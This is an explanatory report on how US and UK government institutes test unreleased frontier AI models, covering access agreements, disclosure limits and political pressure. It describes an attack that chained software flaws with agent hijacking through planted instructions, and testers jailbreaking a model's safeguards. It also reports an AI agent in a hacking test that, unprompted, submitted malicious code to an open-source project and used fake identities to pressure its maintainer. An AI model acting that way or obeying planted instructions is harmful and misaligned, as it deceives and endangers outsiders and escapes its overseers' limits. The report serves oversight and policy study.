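# Public-private co-governance of frontier AI: model testing, compute access and who holds the power to decide

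## What shared oversight means and how to recognise it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about medicine and looking for security holes in a network. A small number of companies, known as developers, train and release frontier models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 governments, mainly in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, have made arrangements with developers to examine the models and limit their dangers. Government institutes test some models before their public release, companies sign pledges, and a few laws require developers to report what they find. Terms like "partnership" and "shared oversight" can describe any of these arrangements, whether the government or the developer makes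 the final decision.

### Why the developer knows more

A government that wants to judge a frontier model knows less about it than its developer does. The developer knows what data went into the model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on the company's own tests. Much of this is kept private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote to help policymakers. Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping the model secure, but it can also hide the use of unlicensed data. An outsider cannot simply build a copy to study, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

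The gap is widest for models that a company has built but not released. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model compresses text, which researchers use to forecast how strong the finished model will be. "Labs rarely share this kind of data," Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which responded to a similar disclosure by OpenAI's chief scientist two weeks earlier. Anthropic's charts ended with three internal models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above the best model Anthropic had released, so anyone who judged the company by its products that week was judging an older and weaker generation.

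The same report also showed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had tended to assume. This matters because under some rules, what a developer must do about a model's risks depends on its training compute (computing power). A regulator who misjudges the compute may also misjudge whether a rule applies. Both companies published voluntarily.

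Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors analyse it. A model that only employees use gets none of this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators therefore have no reliable way of their own to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. These may well be the systems that most need watching, because developers often run them with fewer safeguards (the training and filters that make a released model refuse dangerous requests) and sometimes give them access to the company's own code. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee these systems but could only compel companies to provide it if oversight were already in place. US nuclear regulation avoids this problem by posting inspectors inside the plant.

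Access has limits too. In *Scoping AI Governance* (2021), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Maroussia Lévesque points out that "black box" can mean either a system protected by trade secrets, which its owner could open, or a model so complex that nobody, including its owner, can explain its output. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. A government with full access to a developer's secrets would still not understand the parts of a model's behaviour that the developer cannot explain.

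Governments still want a role, mostly because a major law takes years to pass while the best models improve from month to month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evidence dilemma", because rules made early may be useless or harmful, but harm may occur while governments wait for proof. Access to unreleased models can give them some of the evidence sooner. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) adds that lawmakers and regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules, and that relying heavily on self-regulation leaves the industry unaccountable to those demands. Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI and Clark one with Anthropic, so this criticism of self-regulation came from people with ties to the industry.

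### From self-regulation to command

Arrangements between a state and an industry run along a scale:

- Self-regulation: the company writes its own rules and polices itself.
- Consultation: one side asks for the other's views and then decides alone.
- Voluntary agreement: both sides accept terms, such as testing before release, and either can walk away without a legal penalty.
- Co-regulation: industry helps to write or apply the rules, and a public authority can enforce them.
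- Command: the state sets the rule or gives the order, and punishes a company that disobeys.

Other writers divide the scale slightly differently. The OECD's *Steering AI's Future* distinguishes between informing people, consulting them and collaborating with them. In a summary of Lévesque's paper, Wright (2022) describes co-regulation as the public and private sectors drafting standards and regulations together. Hadfield and Clark propose a hybrid in which the government requires each developer to buy regulatory services from a private regulator.

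A state that regulates by command still needs some help from the company. *Agile Regulation for Clean Energy Innovation*, an article on Canadian energy regulators, reports that early environmental law in North America worked by command and relied heavily on technical experts. In AI, as Wright notes, the private sector has most of the technical expertise. A government that orders a developer to make a model safe may therefore have to ask the developer whether it has done so.

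The scale also combines who writes the rule with how strictly it is enforced. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) treats these as separate dimensions of AI governance, one for private leadership versus shared control and another for the strength of monitoring and enforcement. A single arrangement can also sit on several steps of the scale at once. For example, a law might require every developer to publish a safety plan but let the developer decide what the plan contains. Publishing the plan would then count as command, while deciding its safety content would count as self-regulation. It therefore makes more sense to place each decision on the scale than the whole arrangement.

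### Co-governance, and who gets the seat

In co-governance, government and another party share the power to decide as well as exchanging information. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter the *Harvard Law Review* published in 2025, is the fullest account of the idea for AI. It defines co-governance as a range of models in which people inside and outside government design and carry out policy together. It takes three features of these models from Julien Talpin's work on democratic innovations. Participants hold part of the decision-making authority, have some power to set the agenda, and meet regularly over months or even years, whereas a citizens' jury or a deliberative poll ends after a single event.

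"The people" here means ordinary citizens. The chapter's best example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where more than 14,000 residents a year took part in meetings that decided how to spend over a tenth of the city's budget. Residents then monitored whether the city carried out the decisions. According to research cited in the chapter, corruption fell afterwards, and so did regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to the chapter, the group governing AI should not consist only of legislators, the most powerful companies and the most influential experts, and should answer above all to the public.

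Applying the word to a deal between a government and a developer therefore changes who gains a voice. In Porto Alegre, people who had to live with the decisions gained a voice in making them. In a deal over a frontier model, the company already has a voice, and it is the party that the oversight is meant to restrain. Porto Alegre's government also gave up some of its own authority over the budget, whereas a developer normally starts with the power to release its own model, and the government asks for a share of that power. Such a deal could have all three of the chapter's features, with "government" in place of "the people", and still give citizens no say beyond their vote.

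The chapter is a little loose about where consultation ends. Its discussion of co-governance practices in AI includes a US government request for comment in February 2024, which drew 332 responses and fed into an official report. By the chapter's own criteria this was consultation, because respondents wrote in once, on an agenda that officials had set, and officials made the decisions.

Lévesque's *Scoping AI Governance*, a CIGI paper four years older, warns more sharply that without care about the risks, "cogovernance efforts to alleviate industry power can actually accelerate it". When a public body writes rules with industry, outsiders tend to assume that its input mattered, though they usually cannot verify this. The assumption gives the rules what she calls a "veneer of legitimacy", which makes industry influence harder to challenge than when companies lobbied in the open. At the extreme,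 a company ends up defining what the law means and applying the definition to itself. Lévesque says co-regulation can still push back against industry if governments set it up properly.

Lévesque's argument describes a mechanism, and she made it before any government had tested a frontier model. But the conditions she worried about persist. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, lists three conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI has all of them: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and concentrated resources. Technical standards, a common tool of co-regulation, have the same weakness. Mueller (2025) grants that AI standards are not binding and are open to industry capture, but thinks good institutional design and government support can manage the problem.

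Would a strong central regulator be safer? *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that it would not, since developers could capture that too, and so could the professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, who might want it to slow the technology for their own reasons. That seems right as far as it goes. It means that moving toward command does not remove the danger of capture, and that the details of an arrangement matter more than its place on the scale. (The evidence on when co-regulation has worked comes from older industries such as aviation and finance.)

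### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

The chapter's features and Lévesque's warning turn into questions that a reader can put to an actual agreement:

1. Who gets access, and to what?
2. Who chooses what is tested?
3. Who decides on release?
4. What happens when a side breaks the arrangement or leaves it?
5. Who outside can check?

Suppose a developer called Corvane signs a two-year agreement with a national testing institute. Corvane lets the institute send questions to each new model for three weeks before launch, using tests the institute picks from a list both sides approved at signing. The institute gives its findings to Corvane, which must reply in writing. After each launch, the two publish a jointly approved summary. Either side may leave with 30 days' notice. In the second week of testing Corvane's fourth model, the institute's staff find that it gives a novice useful help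 with a chemical weapon.

The first issue is access. The staff can only question the model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and people who seek evidence from them, including the model, the training data, internal documents, records of real use and the company's technical infrastructure. Corvane has given the staff partial access to the model and no access to the other sources. They cannot tell whether its engineers saw the same problem months ago, because that would be recorded in the internal documents. The agreement also applies only "before launch", so it does not cover a stronger model that Corvane has been using internally since the spring. To cover that model, the two sides could borrow from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which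 proposes that developers report on the capabilities, use, safety measures and governance of their internal models.

The list of tests sets the agenda. Chemical weapons happened to be on it. If the staff had instead noticed that the model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, and nobody had thought of that two years earlier, they would have needed Corvane's consent to follow it up. The institute therefore has some agenda-setting power, but only over the risks that both sides foresaw.

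Corvane replies on Friday that its filters will catch the dangerous requests, and launches on Monday. It has kept every promise it made. But the agreement, whatever its title, is only consultation on the most important decision, whether to launch, because Corvane heard the institute's view and then decided alone. Adding the sentence "Corvane will not launch until the institute agrees in writing" would make that decision shared. A statute that let a minister block the launch would move the arrangement towards command instead, and the institute might have no more say than before.

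Even before anyone uses it, the exit clause can affect how frankly the institute's staff report their findings. If no law requires testing, Corvane can give notice and lose only some goodwill, while the institute loses access to the next model. Staff who know this have a reason to soften their findings. If a law would require similar tests anyway, Corvane gains nothing by leaving and the staff can be blunt. The government can also leave, cut the institute's budget or leak Corvane's secrets, and the agreement gives Corvane no remedy in any of those cases.

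The public sees only a summary that both sides approved. Readers have no way to know whether the chemical weapons finding went into it, and this is the unverifiable input that Lévesque warned about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours disclosures that are available, shareable, legible and verifiable. Verifiability is the hardest of these to get from a document that the company helped to edit.

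Real outside checks have the same problem. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which gave it a large amount of private data and kept the right to redact what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, whereas Corvane's institute has no right even to say that something is missing from the summary. METR could also disagree in public. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, it accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated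 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs", and since September the company has been planning to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of its internal risk teams.

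## How the US government tests unreleased models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, does most of the US government's testing of frontier models. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Developers let CAISI test their models voluntarily, and CAISI does not license them.

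### From two companies to five

The programme began in August 2024, under President Biden, when the unit, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under each memorandum, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after public release. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) adds that the institute meant to work with its British counterpart on suggestions for making the models safer. At the time, California legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI development, so both companies had some reason to show that voluntary testing could work.

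The Trump administration kept the programme and changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. According to NIST (2025), it would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. This made CAISI partly a service to the companies whose models it tests. In autumn 2026 its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

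On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The trade publication MeriTalk identifies these as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not announce which terms had changed, so outsiders cannot assume that the 2024 terms still hold. By then CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, or about two a month since the first agreements.

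Government testing can help a developer earn trust that its own testing, however thorough, can't provide alone. Microsoft presented its agreement as necessary for building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The developer also gets help from government specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and foreign hackers that no company is allowed to know.

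Meta was the most prominent developer not taking part. In June 2026 the White House was publicly urging it to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026). On 4 August Meta attended a meeting in Washington about the draft rules for a separate voluntary review that the president had ordered (Fortune, 2026). Attending committed it to very little, and it is unclear whether Meta has signed a testing agreement since. Testing is voluntary, and a developer that stays out breaks no law, but the episode shows that the White House may publicly urge it by name to join.

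### Inside an evaluation

An evaluation starts from an agreement between CAISI and the developer. The public knows who has signed one and roughly what it is for, but the five-paragraph announcement of May 2026 leaves out most of the details that would show who holds the power: how long CAISI gets with each model, who picks the tests, whether CAISI may publish without the developer's consent, and how either side can leave. The stated aims are to share information, to bring about "voluntary product improvements", and to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and how the United States compares with its rivals. CAISI could achieve all of these without any power to stop a launch.

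The developer then gives CAISI access to the model. According to NIST, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which allow testers to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. If a tester asks the normal version how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that question, but not whether the model could have given a useful answer. If it could, anyone who finds a way around the safeguards could get that answer too. A full evaluation also needs to test the normal version to measure how well the safeguards hold. NIST has made the general practice public, but not which developers follow it or for which models.

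OpenAI's September 2025 post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that CAISI had, for more than a year, evaluated the company's models for their capabilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and other areas that matter for national security. The two sides had recently added the security of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The range of tests can therefore grow, at least when the developer agrees. The announcements leave open whether CAISI could add a subject over a developer's objection.

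To supplement its own staff, CAISI convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. An expert in measurement can design a fair test of whether a model helps with a weapon, but CAISI also needs someone who knows how the weapon works to judge the answers. The taskforce's advice on particular models is not public.

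The agreements also allow some of the work to take place in classified environments. The likely reason is that an evaluator who asks a model about a particular step in making a weapon can reveal that the step matters, and a government would not want that question to pass through a company's ordinary servers. Classification lets the government run tests that no private evaluator could run, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking whether those tests were any good. The developer may face a milder form of the same problem if its own engineers lack the clearance to read why their model failed.

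Finally, CAISI tells the developer what it found. If it found a weakness, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the launch or do nothing. NIST's phrase "voluntary product improvements" suggests that the choice belongs to the developer. That makes the evaluation a form of consultation, as with the invented developer Corvane, but the government is unusually well informed because it has examined the product from the inside.

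### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented example of the process is CAISI's work in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system was built. The team attacked the product only after its release, although people often cite the case as an example of testing before release.

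The team found two previously unreported security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. If the user had asked the agent to deal with their email, for example, the attacker could have read their messages and sent others in their name.

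CAISI at first thought the two conventional software flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked their use. After further analysis, the team found that it could exploit them by combining them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. The combined attack got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections and worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. It reported them to OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed them within one business day.

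Neither half of this attack would have worked alone. A software security specialist might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, as CAISI's own team first did, and an AI specialist might never have looked for them. OpenAI already used selected outside testers to search its products for weaknesses, as CyberScoop points out, so the government team was adding to testing that others had done. This is evidence that such a partnership can find weaknesses a company misses.

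The British side of the collaboration, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It tested both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again, with meetings about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained the classifiers that look for dangerous content. Several problems came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material go in or come out without triggering its checks. AISI probably would not have found these problems by questioning the model alone.

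Nearly all of these details come from OpenAI, the company being tested, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the government's own notice, appeared on 25 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's post. It confirms that both companies made concrete security improvements because of CAISI's research, but it gives no numbers and refers readers to the companies' websites for details. The "approximately 50%" success rate is also hard to interpret because OpenAI did not report how many times the team tried. OpenAI's version may still be accurate, since CAISI is unlikely to have referred readers to an account it thought was false.

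### Did testing ever delay a release?

The testing has changed products. It led OpenAI to fix two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which people were already using, in a day, faster than any formal regulatory order could have. OpenAI also reports that AISI believes the company's biological safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration.

No CAISI finding is publicly known to have delayed a release. In 2026 Anthropic held back the full release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, and first gave it to a limited group of organisations to look for security holes. MeriTalk reported in May that Anthropic was also in talks with US officials about the model. But the decision was Anthropic's, and no public evidence links it to a CAISI test. The government blocked two models later that year, but their developers had already released both. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations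 include some unreleased models, but a company may keep a model private for many reasons, such as that it is unfinished.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. If CAISI warned a developer about a problem and the developer delayed its launch by two weeks to fix it, neither would have to tell anyone, so testing could be working well without any public record of it. It is equally possible that developers have launched models despite serious warnings and not disclosed the warnings. To find out which happens more often, an outsider would need CAISI's dated findings to compare with the launch dates.

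OpenAI concluded from its work with the two institutes that continuing collaboration can go deeper and yield more than one-off evaluations before a launch. The company has an interest in that conclusion, since a test before launch might delay a product and a continuing partnership does not. The ChatGPT Agent case still supports it, because CAISI broke into the finished product, which was connected to real websites. But a flaw found after launch has already exposed users, and not every danger can be fixed in a day. A software patch cannot take back instructions for a weapon that a model has already given to someone.

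### The halt in public reports

For a time, CAISI published some detailed findings of its own. A letter of 26 June 2026 from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites two examples, from September 2025 and May 2026, both reporting significant security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek was not one of CAISI's partners, and its models were already openly available, so CAISI could publish without losing access or revealing a partner's secrets. CAISI had left it to the companies to publish details about the American products it tested in 2025.

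In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which set up the separate voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities. Officials had grown worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

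Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote his letter in response. He accepted that the National Security Agency had an important role, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help other researchers and companies. He also noted that the new order let the agency's director decide when to share the results of its classified assessments with developers. If officials use that power cautiously, secrecy could limit what companies learn from the tests as well as what the public learns.

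Some secrecy is justified. A full report on how a model helps with a pathogen would be dangerous, and so would a working attack on a product that people still use. But CAISI could still publish some information about its tests. OpenAI's post on ChatGPT Agent gave the number of flaws, their possible effects, the success rate and the time taken to fix them. It contained very little that an attacker could use, because the company had already fixed the flaws. CAISI could describe its other tests similarly, giving the subject, the seriousness of the finding and the developer's response. It would have to give less detail about a danger with no quick fix, but it could still disclose that it had found a danger.

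Some work linked to CAISI is still published. In October 2026 Scale, a San Francisco company that makes data and tests for AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Publishing a benchmark helps people measure a danger, but it does not disclose what CAISI found when it tested a particular unreleased model.

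### Money, directors and the White House

CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. At two evaluations a month, that would be a little over $400,000 for each, even if CAISI spent its whole budget on testing. The Associated Press calls the unit "tiny" and reports that staff have left, though it gives no headcount. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer that wants people to trust government approval has reason to want a tester large enough to be credible.

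CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over the same month and resigned in July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason (Quartz, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for less than a month, then became acting director of CAISI while keeping his NIST post (NIST, 2026). The department promised a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in November.

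Meanwhile control was moving towards the White House. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. According to Gizmodo, Cairncross was also one of the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

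The Associated Press story of 8 November described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could now shape judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that findings might be softened or suppressed to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but told the Associated Press in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers and would keep the United States in the lead.

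The two reports differ on how formal the change was but agree on its direction, and a White House official defended it. Neither report describes anyone altering a finding. The commerce secretary could already set CAISI's priorities and, as the renegotiated agreements show, change its terms with developers, so CAISI never had the independence of a court. The new arrangement puts its testers closer to officials who are also responsible for keeping American AI ahead of China's. If those officials asked for a softer report, the halt in publication would make it very hard for outsiders to notice.

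## How the UK AI Security Institute gets access to models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although no British law requires the companies to provide them. It relies on a 2023 promise, a few signed memoranda and the developers' wish to know what its testers find. This arrangement worked for almost three years, until a request from Washington interrupted it in September 2026.

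### From a promise to a memorandum

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Governments and leading developers agreed there to work together on testing models before and after release, but the agreement had no legal force. Sunak used the summit to launch AISI, at first called the AI Safety Institute, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of gathering evidence, because governments needed to understand AI better to write effective rules for it. Showing an unreleased model to researchers is less risky for a company than showing it to an inspector who could refuse it a licence.

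The institute also needed staff who could test models. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in a post for the AI Safety Institute that the department had one AI researcher when he arrived in Whitehall in June 2023. A year later he had more than 30. The AI Security Institute now lists over 100 technical staff on its home page, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says it can operate like a start-up. Going by the Associated Press's comparison with CAISI, its budget is roughly $80 million a year. AISI's home page gives no total for the models it has tested, so the two governments' value for money is hard to compare.

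AISI's staff spent thousands of hours building tests for hacking, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents, the strength of safeguards and effects on society. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), citing DSIT's annual report, credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Such findings are useful to developers, as AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, described above, shows.

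In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. With access to specialist software, the model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. In most cases, testers got past its safeguards with jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into answering a forbidden request) that were already public. AISI noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The two institutes published the results after the model went on sale, and Anthropic continued to work with both.

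The British government later put its relations with developers into writing, signing memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) followed in December and promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, along with information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The agreement is voluntary, not legally binding, and runs for 36 months. It does not define "priority" or promise access before release, so Google DeepMind could hand over a model on launch day without clearly breaking any of the terms. It also does not say who picks the tests or who may publish the results.

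The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a separate agreement on research. The two sides share data and ideas and publish papers together. They started with AI's effect on the economy and ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before answering. This gives the institute's researchers a view of the technology that they would not get by only sending questions to a finished model.

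It also makes the tester a partner of the company it tests. For *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, Kahn (2025) asked the company whether AISI could stay objective. William Isaac, a director at Google DeepMind, did not answer directly, but called the research "a separate kind of relationship", involving no money and aimed at future questions rather than current models. Publishing the joint work helps because others can check it. The bigger danger is that researchers come to depend on the company, since anyone who hopes to write another paper with it has a reason not to annoy it. The government has reasons of its own, because the same memorandum covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service and a version of Gemini for English schools. The memorandum states that taking part will not help or harm Google when it competes for contracts, but has no similar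 rule to keep AISI's testers apart from the partnership.

### When the tests reached real people

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could hack, and had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, agents used that access to act against people and systems outside the test. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

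In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It then created fake online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the malicious code. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would have reached people who later installed the software. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, as Alspach (2026) stressed in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

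AISI made the incident public on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It committed to three changes before resuming them:

- tighter controls on what agents can reach on the internet
- monitoring of tests while they run, rather than only afterwards
- a fresh look at how it designs the tests and the computer environments in which they take place

The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, helped with the work. On 1 October the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the first phase was complete and that most evaluation activity could resume, though more work remained.

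These precautions may make a test underestimate the danger, because an agent without internet access can't show everything it would do online. Somebody has to decide how much risk to strangers is acceptable for a more realistic test. In this case AISI decided alone, and the maintainer who received the malicious code had no say.

AISI was open about its failure, and the reference number of its incident report contains the date 28 July, only a week before publication. Anthropic also analysed its model's behaviour, which gives outsiders a second account to compare. But AISI itself investigated the incident, chose the remedies and announced that it had done enough to resume, with help only from another part of the same government. A developer that handled a similar accident this way would face calls for an independent inquiry, and a public tester needs one too, ideally run by a body that can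 keep dangerous tests suspended until it is satisfied.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

AISI had not yet resumed those tests when its access to models came into doubt. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, with relaxed safeguards and only for approved users. It did not submit the model to AISI first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The story came from the *Financial Times*, but two on-the-record statements support it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute did not have it.

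AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model, which launched that week, on 3 September. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "critical". Asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

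Even with access, AISI might not have been able to examine Mythos 5.1 properly. The model's main danger was its skill at hacking, and AISI had suspended the riskiest tests of that skill. No public evidence links the suspension to Anthropic's decision.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request reportedly came from Sean Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the request as covering the models launched on 22 September, and says Anthropic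 had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The evidence for the request is good but indirect. Politico relied on unnamed sources, including a senior administration official who defended the policy, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies refused to comment, and the White House did not respond. Neither company has publicly confirmed receiving the request or withholding a model from AISI because of it. The claim that AISI was left out for Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna comes only from press reports.

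The American official also told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing Astra. Otherwise, either the White House had changed how strictly it applied the policy, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. Trump's representatives and both companies did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test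 the latest models. Asked how long the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story and the *Telegraph*'s. Measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days, during which Anthropic and OpenAI released several models. Narayan's announcement was about future access, and it is not publicly known whether AISI later received the models it had missed.

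Both companies had treated AISI's access as a matter between themselves and the British government. Yet the US government could suspend that access with a request that, as far as anyone has reported, had no legal force. Anthropic had particular reason to comply, because the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two of its models in June. An agreement with a developer therefore secures AISI's access only as long as the developer's own government does not object.

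### What the other institutes can offer

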